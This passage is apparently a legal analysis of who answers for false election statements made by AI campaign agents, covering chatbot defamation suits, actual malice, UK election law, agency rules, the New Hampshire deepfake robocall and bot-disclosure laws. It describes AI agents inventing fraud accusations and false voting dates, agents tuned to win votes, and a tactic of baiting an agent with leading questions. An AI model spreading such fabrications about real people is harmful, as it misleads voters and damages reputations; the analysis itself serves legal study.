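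On actual malice, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. According to AEI, she required awareness about "the specific challenged output itself", not just about the possibility of mistakes. She also rejected the negligence claim. She reasoned that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, since otherwise no developer, however careful, could operate a language model (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

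One trial judge made the ruling on unusually weak facts. The only reader did not believe the claim, and Walters did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Goldman reads the decision as implying that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice. If that were the law, a campaign could protect itself by telling its agent to be truthful, even though that instruction has worked poorly in experiments.

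### Doubt about one statement

In the recklessness argument, "reckless" can mean two things. In much of criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously take a serious and unjustified risk, even when harm is unlikely on any one occasion. A driver who speeds through red lights is reckless even though most such trips end without a crash. In American defamation law, a publisher is reckless only if they seriously doubted the specific statement or were highly aware that it was probably false.

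A campaign that deploys an AI agent can be reckless in the criminal sense without meeting the defamation standard. If 6 percent of the agent's messages are false, a campaign that sends 20,000 can be practically certain that some are false, but each message is 94 percent likely to be accurate. Similarly, a newspaper editor knows that the paper will print errors this year but is not reckless about every article.

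The comparison with newspapers has a weakness, because somebody at a newspaper reads each article and forms a belief about it, while nobody at the campaign has any belief about an unread reply. The serious-doubt standard rests on the assumption that the publisher has considered the statement, and it would be odd if a campaign could escape the standard by having nobody review its replies.

The Supreme Court has limited how far speakers can escape liability by avoiding the facts. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), an Ohio newspaper had published damaging accusations against a candidate for judge without interviewing a key witness or listening to a recording that might have disproved the story. The Court held that a failure to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can. An email from a campaign manager asking the vendor to stop sending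 transcripts because "we don't want to know" would therefore be strong evidence against the campaign, but actual malice would be much harder to prove if a busy campaign had never asked for transcripts.

Detailed testing can also turn a vendor's general knowledge that its agent makes errors into something closer to knowledge of a particular false statement. Suppose the vendor asks the agent ten times whether the opponent has ever been in legal trouble, and the agent invents an investigation six times. If the vendor then deploys the agent unchanged, the vendor knows before any voter asks this question that the answer will probably be false. Cason's reasoning does not rule out liability in such a case, although no court appears to have decided one. The recklessness argument is therefore much stronger when it relies on a known fault that produced the statement at issue than when it relies on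 an overall error rate, which is a weak basis.

### Cases where readers believed the output

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case than Walters because it can point to readers who apparently believed what the machine wrote. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River. The claim closely resembles statement B because both describe official action over dishonesty that never happened.

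Wolf River sued Google in a state court in March 2025. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a deadline, and a federal judge sent it back, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google was at fault. The law firm Quinn Emanuel presents the case as a test of what happens when users don't know that a statement is a hallucination, a question Walters left open. A win for Wolf River might not help a candidate much, because a candidate must prove actual malice, while businesses that are not public figures can generally win a defamation case by proving negligence.

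### Notice followed by failure to correct

The activist Robby Starbuck based his claims partly on what the companies did after he complained. He first sued Meta, saying its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI, and that no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot by late 2025.

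Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October, alleging that its AI products had invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him, among other things. He had posted complaints to Google executives in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who had tried to help wrote that she had failed and had resigned. His lawyers then sent two notices, which Google's legal department received on or about July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements at issue in the lawsuit came after the second notice, the first of them on August 14.

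On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Walters had presented no evidence that anyone could have known about the false output, whereas Starbuck alleged that Google knew and did nothing. The ruling decides little about whether Google was at fault, because at that stage Delaware courts accept the claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether the claim could succeed. Adams had not seen the notices and did not know which statements they identified. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

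Starbuck also relied on answers in which Google's AI "admitted" that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. Adams allowed this allegation to stand for now. The Volokh Conspiracy had called such admissions "red herrings", which seems right, because a model that invents crimes can also invent an explanation of its own design. It gave more weight to the allegation that Google had notice, suggesting that there might be actual malice if Google kept publishing the falsehoods after executives and lawyers knew about them.

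A similar case is under way in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed a new complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 but continued to publish false claims about him into September 2026. Some of the later claims differed from those he had first complained about, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If the case goes further, the court may have to decide whether notice of one falsehood counts as notice of its variations, which would matter a great deal for an agent that writes new wording for every message.

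A German court has already ruled against Google after such a notice. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that two companies had sent a formal warning about search summaries linking them to fraud, but a search in February 2026 still returned similar text. In May the court ordered Google to stop. According to Connor, it rejected Google's defence that users know not to trust AI blindly, and Google said it would appeal. German law allows an order like this without proof of fault, so the ruling is of little help in defining recklessness. It suggests that a complaint can lead to a quick remedy when the claimant wants the statement stopped rather than damages.

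### Reasonable grounds in the UK

Never having read B helps the campaign in an American defamation case, because it never doubted the claim. But section 106 of the UK's Representation of the People Act requires the accused to show an honest belief based on reasonable grounds, so the campaign's case is weaker if it never read B and therefore never believed the claim.

The campaign might argue that it believed everything its agent sent, much as a candidate might trust an experienced volunteer's leaflet without reading it. It could offer some grounds for that trust, such as a vendor's test of the agent with hostile questions, or a filter that blocks accusations of crime unless an approved document supports them. If the agent could send only approved answers, the campaign would have grounds for believing each one.

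These grounds are weaker for an agent that composes its own replies. A campaign that knows the error rate can reasonably think any one message is probably true, but not that all of them are. In the Woolas case, the election court looked for grounds for the particular claim that the opponent had broken a promise, and found none. A court that did the same with B would find no document, witness or news report to support it. The defence would probably fail, provided the court regarded the campaign as having made or published the statement. No court appears to have applied section 106 to an AI system.

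India's law on false election statements covers a speaker who does not believe the statement to be true. Someone who has never seen a statement does not believe it, so the law, read literally, would be harsher on a campaign that ignored its agent's false messages than on one that read and believed them. A court might avoid this result by requiring the speaker to have considered the statement.

### Judging machines by objective standards

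Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice, because it has no intentions in the way humans do. They also think that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They propose two changes:

- The law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
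- If a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human speaker, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program should have to act reasonably instead.

For false statements, Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The model's designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the system, filter harmful output and update it as problems appear. A warning to users would not excuse a poor design. People who use a model to produce text likely to be defamatory would also have to take reasonable steps to verify it before publishing.

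In the running example, this approach shifts attention from what anyone thought about statement B to how the vendor built the agent. Training the agent to win votes without measuring the effect on accuracy would be evidence of negligence, and so would letting it discuss criminal accusations without a source.

Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. An outside brief in his case proposed making claimants identify "a reasonable alternative design" that would have prevented the false output, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. A candidate could identify one more easily than Walters could, because ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything while a campaign agent deals with one race. The agent's vendor could use a fixed answer for polling dates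 and check claims about votes against the official record.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persistently pursued goals and developed their own strategies. A court might take this approach if an agent kept repeating statement B because the statement won votes. But in the experiments with real people, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones, so most of an agent's falsehoods look more like errors than tactics.

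### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the main obstacle to these proposals is constitutional. The Supreme Court requires public officials who sue for defamation to prove actual malice, so that fear of liability doesn't deter people from making true statements, and a state legislature cannot replace that rule with a negligence standard. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about online threats, the Court again required proof of a subjective mental state for similar reasons, though it held that recklessness was enough.

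Ayres and Balkin reply that these reasons don't apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. But the people who pay damages can be frightened, and a vendor might respond by keeping its agent from discussing the opponent at all. A negligence rule would also treat the same sentence differently depending on whether a person or a program delivered it. If a volunteer honestly but carelessly told a voter that prosecutors had investigated the opponent, the opponent would lose her defamation case, but she might win if an agent had sent the same statement.

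Ayres and Balkin also consider whether voters' right to hear AI speech would change the standard. They say that protection is generally the same whether it rests on the speaker's rights or the listener's. This may help their opponents, because it suggests that the actual malice rule should also apply to speech protected for the listener's sake.

The objection is strongest against damages, which can ruin a small campaign. It is weaker against a duty to stop or correct a statement once someone has shown it to be false, because a campaign that has to send a correction loses little legitimate speech. The actual malice rule for defamation also doesn't directly cover statement C, the false voting day, since C harms nobody's reputation.

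### The test statements before and after a complaint

The table assumes that a complaint with evidence reaches someone at the campaign who could act on it, and that a court would treat the agent's statements as the campaign's own.

| Statement | Before the complaint | If the agent repeats it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: false claim about a vote | South Korea: prosecutors must show that the campaign accepted the risk. South Australia: no proof of fault needed if the text is an advertisement. US defamation: fault unlikely | South Korea: knowledge is much easier to prove. South Australia: no change. US defamation: fault is provable, but harm to reputation is doubtful |
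| B: false claim of a fraud investigation | US defamation: actual malice unlikely. Canada: no knowledge. UK: the defence of reasonable belief probably fails | US defamation: a plausible claim. Canada: knowledge, if the law covers past investigations. UK: no realistic defence |
| C: false voting day | Virginia: neither knowledge nor intent. Australia: an offence unless the campaign couldn't reasonably have known | Virginia: knowledge, and an argument for intent. Australia: no realistic defence |

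A complaint about A or C can come with proof, such as a link to the voting record or the election calendar. The opponent may only be able to deny B. American courts don't usually treat a denial as proof that the publisher knew a statement was false, because politicians deny true accusations too. But a newspaper that ignores a denial normally has a source for its story, while a campaign that searches its files for the origin of B will find nothing. If the campaign keeps sending B after that search, it would be hard to call this an honest mistake.

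Virginia requires intent to impede the voter, which remains hard to prove even after a complaint about C. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule from tort law that treats people as intending results they know are substantially certain. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against a campaign that left its agent running after learning that it was telling people to vote on Wednesday. A criminal court might still require evidence that someone wanted those people to miss the election.

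Actual malice depends on the publisher's state of mind when the statement goes out, as AEI explains. If a complaint about B arrives after 120 of the 200 voters have received B, it can prove knowledge only for the remaining 80 messages. A refusal to retract may also be evidence of what the campaign thought earlier, but it is weak evidence if nobody had read the messages.

The opponent may also never find out what to complain about. People with access to the transcripts are best placed to notice a false statement early, but the actual malice standard gives them a reason not to look. A campaign that reviews the transcripts and finds B must act or risk liability, while one that never reviews them can truthfully say it had no doubts. A negligence standard reverses this incentive, because failing to review the transcripts could itself be negligent.

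## Who answers for what the agent says

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it when its statement breaks the law. An accuser has to show attribution, meaning that the law treats the statement as the act of some person or organisation. The possible defendants in the running example are the candidate, the campaign committee that raises and spends the money, the vendor and the developer. None of them wrote statement B, the false claim that prosecutors investigated the opponent for fraud.

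### Ordinary agency law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A campaign's press officer is an agent in this sense. Principals usually answer for what their agents say in three situations:

- Actual authority: the principal asked for the statement, or making such statements is part of the job.
- Employment: the agent is an employee and made the statement in the course of work, even if it was against instructions.
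- Apparent authority: the principal gave other people good reason to think that the agent spoke for it.

An English court applied these ideas to a campaign in a case described in Inforrm's *Case Law, Monir v Wood* (2019). The chairman of UKIP's Bristol branch, a candidate in 2015, had handed the branch's Twitter account to its campaign manager. The judge held the chairman liable for a defamatory tweet the manager posted. The account was registered to the chairman's email address, he could change the password at any time, and he had assigned the manager to campaign on it.

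A campaign has similar control over an AI agent, but software can't agree to act for anyone. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law that US judges often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This makes the agent's statements easier to attribute to the campaign, which can't claim that its instrument exceeded its authority. But it also removes a route to liability. If a paid staff member carelessly tells a voter something false, the employer can be liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the accuser has to find fault in how the campaign or the vendor used it.

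### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot says is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site correctly stated that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

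Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

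The *Moffatt* decision has little authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and thought its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the result is hardly surprising, because the law already held people liable for their pre-programmed tools, as Sookman (2024) notes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A court would probably also treat a text from a campaign's number as the campaign's own statement.

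Moffatt's legal claim, negligent misrepresentation, would be less useful in an election. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that he reasonably relied on its careless statement and that he lost money as a result. A voter who believes statement B loses no money, and the opponent it harms never relied on it. A voter who relies on statement C, the false voting day, loses a vote, which has no monetary value, and isn't the campaign's customer, as Moffatt was the airline's.

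### The candidate

In the United States, a candidate isn't automatically liable for a false statement by their campaign committee. The opponent normally has to show that the candidate took part in making the statement or approved it. This protects candidates from having to pay damages over texts they never saw.

British election law is stricter. The High Court's *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015), the judgment that removed Lutfur Rahman as mayor of Tower Hamlets, explains that candidates generally answer for illegal practices by their agents, even agents who acted without their knowledge or against their express instructions. "Agent" has a much wider meaning here than in ordinary law and includes canvassers, committees and members of the campaign team whom the candidate has never met. Judges in an 1874 case thought corruption would be almost impossible to prevent under the ordinary rules.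 The court in a 1906 case added that a candidate who employs someone to get votes can't keep the benefit of that person's illegal acts, but conceded that this was hard on candidates.

Under section 159 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, a winning candidate loses the seat if an election court reports them guilty, personally or through agents. *The Regulation of the Campaign and Electoral Offences* (2015) notes that because losing candidates have no seat to forfeit, only a criminal prosecution can make the law effective against them.

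Parliament made the rule narrower for false statements about a candidate's character. Every parliamentary candidate must appoint an election agent, and the candidate still answers for such statements if that agent makes them. Under section 106(2), the candidate answers for a statement by another member of the team only if the candidate or election agent authorised it, consented to it or paid for its circulation, or if it "procured or materially assisted" the candidate's victory.

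Even then, the candidate may be able to keep the seat. Under section 158 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, a candidate who is guilty only through agents must prove all of the following:

- The candidate and election agent committed no offence themselves, and the others acted against their orders and without their approval.
- The candidate and election agent took all reasonable means to prevent offences.
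- The offences were trivial, unimportant and limited.
- The campaign was otherwise free of corrupt and illegal practices.

Instructing the agent to be accurate would help meet the first condition. For the second, an election court might also expect the campaign to test the agent and regularly check its transcripts. The third would be hard to meet, because a false fraud accusation sent to 200 voters is not trivial.

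Section 167 of the same Act is more promising for the candidate. It lets a court excuse an illegal practice that arose from "inadvertence", accidental miscalculation or a similar cause, as long as nobody acted in bad faith. According to WLR Daily's *Finch and another v Richardson* (2008), even ignorance of the law can count as inadvertence. An AI agent's unplanned falsehood seems to fit the term well. A court might be less forgiving if the campaign knew about the agent's errors and used it anyway.

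### Whether the British rule could apply to software

The wording of section 106 makes it hard to treat an AI agent as an "agent" in the election-law sense, even though it does what canvassers do. Only a person, or a director of an organisation, can commit the offence. If software can't commit an illegal practice, the candidate can't be guilty of one through it.

An election court has two better ways to hold the candidate responsible. It could treat the software as a tool and hold that whoever ran it for the campaign "made or published" statement B. If that person was the election agent, the protections in section 106(2) would not apply. Or it could treat the vendor as the candidate's agent, since a company that a campaign pays to win votes closely matches the 1906 description. The campaign has also paid to circulate the vendor's messages, which may satisfy section 106(2) even though nobody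 at the campaign knew what was in statement B. The vendor's directors could be personally guilty, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. No court appears to have decided either point. Because illegal practices are also crimes, the petitioner must prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

The best argument for extending the rule is that candidates who could lose their seats over messages they hadn't read would have a strong reason to have somebody read them. The argument against it is that voters would lose their chosen representative over an error that may have changed no votes. The rule could also invite sabotage. A rival's supporters could ask the agent leading questions until it made an accusation, then use the transcript in a petition. A court could discount messages that misled nobody, but it would need the vendor's records to tell whether a conversation was a trap.

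Section 111 of the 1983 Act, a related provision, also fits machines poorly. It makes it an offence to hire "a person" as a paid canvasser. A British campaign therefore can't pay a student to persuade voters on their doorsteps, but it may be able to pay for software that persuades 20,000 of them by text. A court could prevent this by treating the software vendor as the paid canvasser, since a company is a person in law.

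### The campaign committee

The committee is the most obvious defendant. It ordered the outreach, chose which voters to contact and let the agent use its name, so it would have trouble denying that the agent's replies were its own statements.

For an American opponent suing over B, the harder problem is proving actual malice, because different people hold the relevant facts. The campaign's researchers know that no prosecutor ever investigated the opponent, but they haven't seen the message. The vendor's staff can see the message but may know nothing about the opponent. US courts look for actual malice in specific individuals, so they don't usually combine what the two groups know.

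The vendor's knowledge may not count against the campaign. US courts have generally refused to hold a magazine responsible for the actual malice of a freelance writer, as opposed to an employee, and a vendor is more like a freelancer. An opponent who discovers B should send the evidence to both the campaign and the vendor, so that neither can say only the other knew.

One advantage of putting the duty on the committee is that the committee can decide not to use an agent, or to use one that sends only approved text. But committees often have little money left after an election, and many close down. A small campaign may also lack the skill to test a language model and so have to trust the vendor.

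### The vendor and its contract

The vendor can see every conversation and change or stop the agent, so it is the party best placed to prevent a repeated falsehood. It also sells to many campaigns, so one improvement, such as a filter on accusations of crime, protects opponents in all of those campaigns' races. An opponent could sue the vendor for defamation as a publisher of the message, though in the United States it would have the same actual malice defence as the campaign.

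Vendors can reply that the campaign knows the opponent's record far better than they do. Heavy liability might also drive small vendors out of the market and leave campaigns to run agents themselves, with less testing. These are good arguments against making vendors guarantee every sentence, but weaker ones against requiring them to keep records, test for obvious faults and act on complaints, because nobody else can do those things as cheaply.

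Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, argues in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* that "if AI answers a voter, the campaign owns that answer." He also wants agents to use approved material, keep records that staff can review and pass difficult questions to a person. These are sensible precautions, but Carroll sells such agents, and a vendor benefits if its clients are held responsible for the agents' errors.

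A vendor's contract with a campaign may disclaim any promise of accuracy, cap the vendor's liability, or require the campaign to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues (an indemnity). Suppose a vendor charges $40,000 and caps its liability at that amount. If an opponent wins $300,000 from the campaign, the campaign can recover at most $40,000 from the vendor.

A contract between the campaign and the vendor binds only those two parties, so the opponent can still sue the vendor directly. No contract can transfer a criminal conviction or the loss of a seat. Contracts can make falsehoods less likely, for example by giving the campaign full transcripts and requiring the vendor to stop the agent within an hour of a complaint. Vendors rarely publish their agreements with campaigns, so it is uncertain how many include such terms.

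### The developer and product liability

The developer of the underlying model is the party least involved in the election. Like OpenAI in the Walters case, it can argue that none of its staff could have known that a specific answer would be false. If a vendor has retrained the model, the developer can also argue that the vendor changed the product.

There is still a case for giving developers some duty. Most of the flagged messages in El and Zou's experiment did not depend on training for votes, and developers have the most influence over a model's starting error rate. But they don't know which race their model will work in, and they can't check claims about thousands of local candidates. A duty to publish error rates and warn vendors would suit their position better than liability for statement B. If they also had to answer for B, they might block all political questions, including those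 about where to vote.

Product liability law might seem to avoid the problem of knowledge, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability toward an injured person by contract.

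The directive, however, covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover damage to a candidate's reputation or the loss of a vote or an election. These limits make sense for a system of liability without fault, since a court can put a value on a burned house much more easily than on a changed vote. But a European opponent would still have to use defamation or election law.

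### The New Hampshire robocall

The best record of how authorities divide blame among several parties comes from a fake phone call that thousands of New Hampshire voters heard on January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to stay at home, saying, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in November.

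The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, reconstructed the events in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, including Biden's favourite word, "malarkey", and had an acquaintance make the recording for $150. Kramer deliberately chose a caller ID number that belonged to someone leading a campaign for Biden in the state. He then emailed the recording and a list of voters to Voice Broadcasting, a calling company, with instructions about timing. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation.

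NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) identifies the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a street magician. It reports that Kramer was then working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, and that Phillips denied knowing about the calls. Kramer said he had meant them as a warning about AI. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that Carpenter used a voice generator from ElevenLabs and said the recordings took about 20 minutes.

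The carrier Lingo Telecom put about 2,000 of the calls on the public network. The FCC found that Lingo had apparently marked them with the highest level of assurance that the caller ID was genuine. Perkins Coie reports that Lingo later paid $1 million and agreed to a compliance programme.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency did not accuse him or Lingo of breaking the main robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). Kramer may never pay the fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such penalties, reasoning that nobody has to pay one until after a fresh jury trial, as Mayer Brown explains in *Supreme Court Upholds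 FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

The calls also led the FCC to rule on February 8, 2024, that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the robocall law, so callers need the recipient's prior consent unless an exemption applies. The ruling applies even if a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). It would probably cover AI phone calls like those Ashley made in Pennsylvania. It doesn't require consent for using AI to write text, according to Squire Patton Boggs's *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024), so it wouldn't cover the agent in the running example.

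New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued, among other things, that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, according to WSHU's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

The League of Women Voters and three voters had more success in a civil case. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge accepted their allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal did not block the case, because civil claims require less proof. Kramer was liable for calls placed by companies acting as his agents. Each voter could recover $7,500, even though all three recognised the call as fake and voted,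 because the statutes set fixed sums that the court could triple for deliberate violations. After the court entered judgment in November 2025, Kramer said he would not pay, according to an Associated Press report carried by First Amendment Watch's *Political Speech*.

| Party | Role | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Phillips | Candidate who employed Kramer | No reported penalty; denied knowledge |
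| Steve Kramer | Planned the calls and wrote the script | $6 million FCC penalty; acquittal; $22,500 civil judgment |
| Paul Carpenter | Made the recording | No reported penalty |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice tool | No reported penalty; closed Carpenter's account |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Made the calls | Settled the civil case with a consent judgment |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried some of the calls | $1 million settlement; plaintiffs dropped the civil claims |

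The authorities focused on Kramer, who planned the deception, and the companies that delivered it. Phillips, the candidate, and the maker of the AI tool paid nothing. This seems fair in this case, since Kramer's emails recorded his plan and nobody showed that Phillips knew about it.

The successful claims against Kramer would be much harder to repeat for the agent in the running example, because no one wrote its false statements or ordered anyone to send them. Those claims also depended on the false caller ID, the artificial voice, the missing disclosures and the attempt to intimidate voters. An agent that texts from the campaign's own number and names its sponsor could send statement B without doing any of these things. The civil judgment is also weak authority, because Kramer did not contest the case.

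### California's rule against blaming the machine

California has since barred the argument that Rivers rejected in Moffatt. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316), in effect since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers developers, vendors and campaigns.

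The bill's practical effect may be small. In its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully. Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text meets that concern by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

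Under AB 316, a campaign can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent made up B on its own. But the opponent still has to prove every element of the case, including actual malice, so the campaign can argue that nobody there knew the agent would make up B. AB 316 doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions.

### Who would answer for statement B

Suppose 200 voters have received B and the opponent has obtained one copy. The table shows the main options before anyone has complained.

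| Party | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The opponent can sue for defamation, but must show personal involvement and actual malice | The opponent can petition to remove the candidate if the candidate won |
| Campaign committee or local party | The opponent can sue, but probably can't prove actual malice | The opponent can sue for libel without proving fault, but must show serious harm |
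| Vendor | The opponent can sue, with the same difficulty | The opponent can sue for libel; prosecutors could charge the directors under section 106 |
| Developer | The opponent can sue, but would probably lose, as Walters did | Section 106 is unlikely to apply, because the developer had no purpose of affecting the election |

The voters probably have no claim in either country. In the United States, quite possibly nobody would answer for the first 200 copies, even if everyone agreed that B was false and that the campaign's system sent it. After a complaint, the campaign and the vendor become realistic defendants for any further copies.

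British law leaves a smaller gap, but the opponent must normally file a petition within 21 days of the result. If B is discovered a month later, prosecutors can still act, but the opponent has probably lost the chance to challenge the seat.

### Operators outside the campaign or out of reach

In Wisconsin, an outside group ordered the texts. Such a group is responsible for what its own agent says, but the candidate generally isn't, unless the two worked together. A candidate can therefore benefit from an agent without taking on any of the risk, and the group may have disbanded by the time anyone sues.

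Britain limits this in two ways. Under section 75, outsiders can spend only small amounts to promote a candidate without the election agent's written permission. Section 164 makes the election void if illegal practices on a candidate's behalf are so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result, even if the candidate had nothing to do with them. The candidate is then barred from the rerun, according to the Rahman judgment. For an AI agent's false statements, the petitioner would still have to prove that some person had committed an illegal practice on that scale.

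Foreign operators are harder to hold to account. An American opponent could win a judgment against a foreign company with no assets in the United States, but collecting the money would depend on a foreign court. Criminal prosecution would depend on extradition. An American campaign that hires a foreign vendor still answers for its own part, so accountability is hardest to enforce when a foreign group acts alone.

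Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can make a vendor unnecessary. Training runs like El and Zou's are so cheap that one technically skilled supporter could build an agent at home. That person would be both campaign and vendor, and would answer for the agent if anyone could identify them. The model's developer could say that it never saw the conversations and could not have stopped them. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product remains liable for that product.

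Investigators found Kramer because Lingo named Life as its customer, Life named Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting had taken its orders from him. A supporter who runs a downloaded model through throwaway accounts on a messaging app might leave investigators no chain of customers to follow.

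## Duties to disclose that a machine is speaking

Disclosure laws don't forbid false statements. They make whoever sends a message tell voters something about where it came from. News coverage often confuses three separate duties:

| Duty | What the voter learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor identification | Who paid for or published the message | "Paid for by Friends of Maria Lopez" |
| Content label | That AI made or altered the content | "This image was made with AI" |
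| Bot notice | That a machine is conducting the conversation | "I'm an AI assistant for the Lopez campaign" |

A campaign can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. A text that begins "Paid for by Friends of Maria Lopez. What matters most to you this year?" names its sponsor but lets the voter assume a volunteer will read the answer. The duty to give a bot notice is the most relevant to the running example, because the agent's texts contain no fabricated picture or voice.

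### Bot notices in American states

California passed its bot law in 2018. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the user also means to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Disclosing the bot is a defence, but a campaign that isn't trying to deceive anyone doesn't have to disclose it.

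The law may not cover text messages either. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, "online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, while an ordinary text travels over the phone network.

California and North Dakota laws do not require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, although Javaid reported that they do. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a label on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human", and it exempts content that uses AI only to generate text. It would probably cover AI phone calls like Ashley's, but not the agent's texts. A companion law is more relevant to statements A and B, the false claims about an opponent's vote and a fraud investigation, because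 it extended the state's ban on false information in political advertisements to text messages, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). However, that ban is open to the objections that defeated Ohio's.

New Jersey has had a stronger bot law since July 2020. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) prohibits using an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or public question without clearly disclosing the bot at the outset. The state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. "Online" includes mobile applications, defined as software that people use on a mobile device, so the state could argue that a phone's messaging app qualifies. A campaign could reply that the definition covers public-facing services, not private messages.

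A pending bill, A4729, would remove most of that doubt. *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) explains that the bill covers chatbots that use generative AI to give voters information about election procedures or about a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions or qualifications. The required notice would have to come before the content and be hard to remove, where that is technically feasible. According to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026), the bill has been in the Assembly's appropriations committee since May 11, and Orrick's *New Jersey* does not list it among the state's AI laws.

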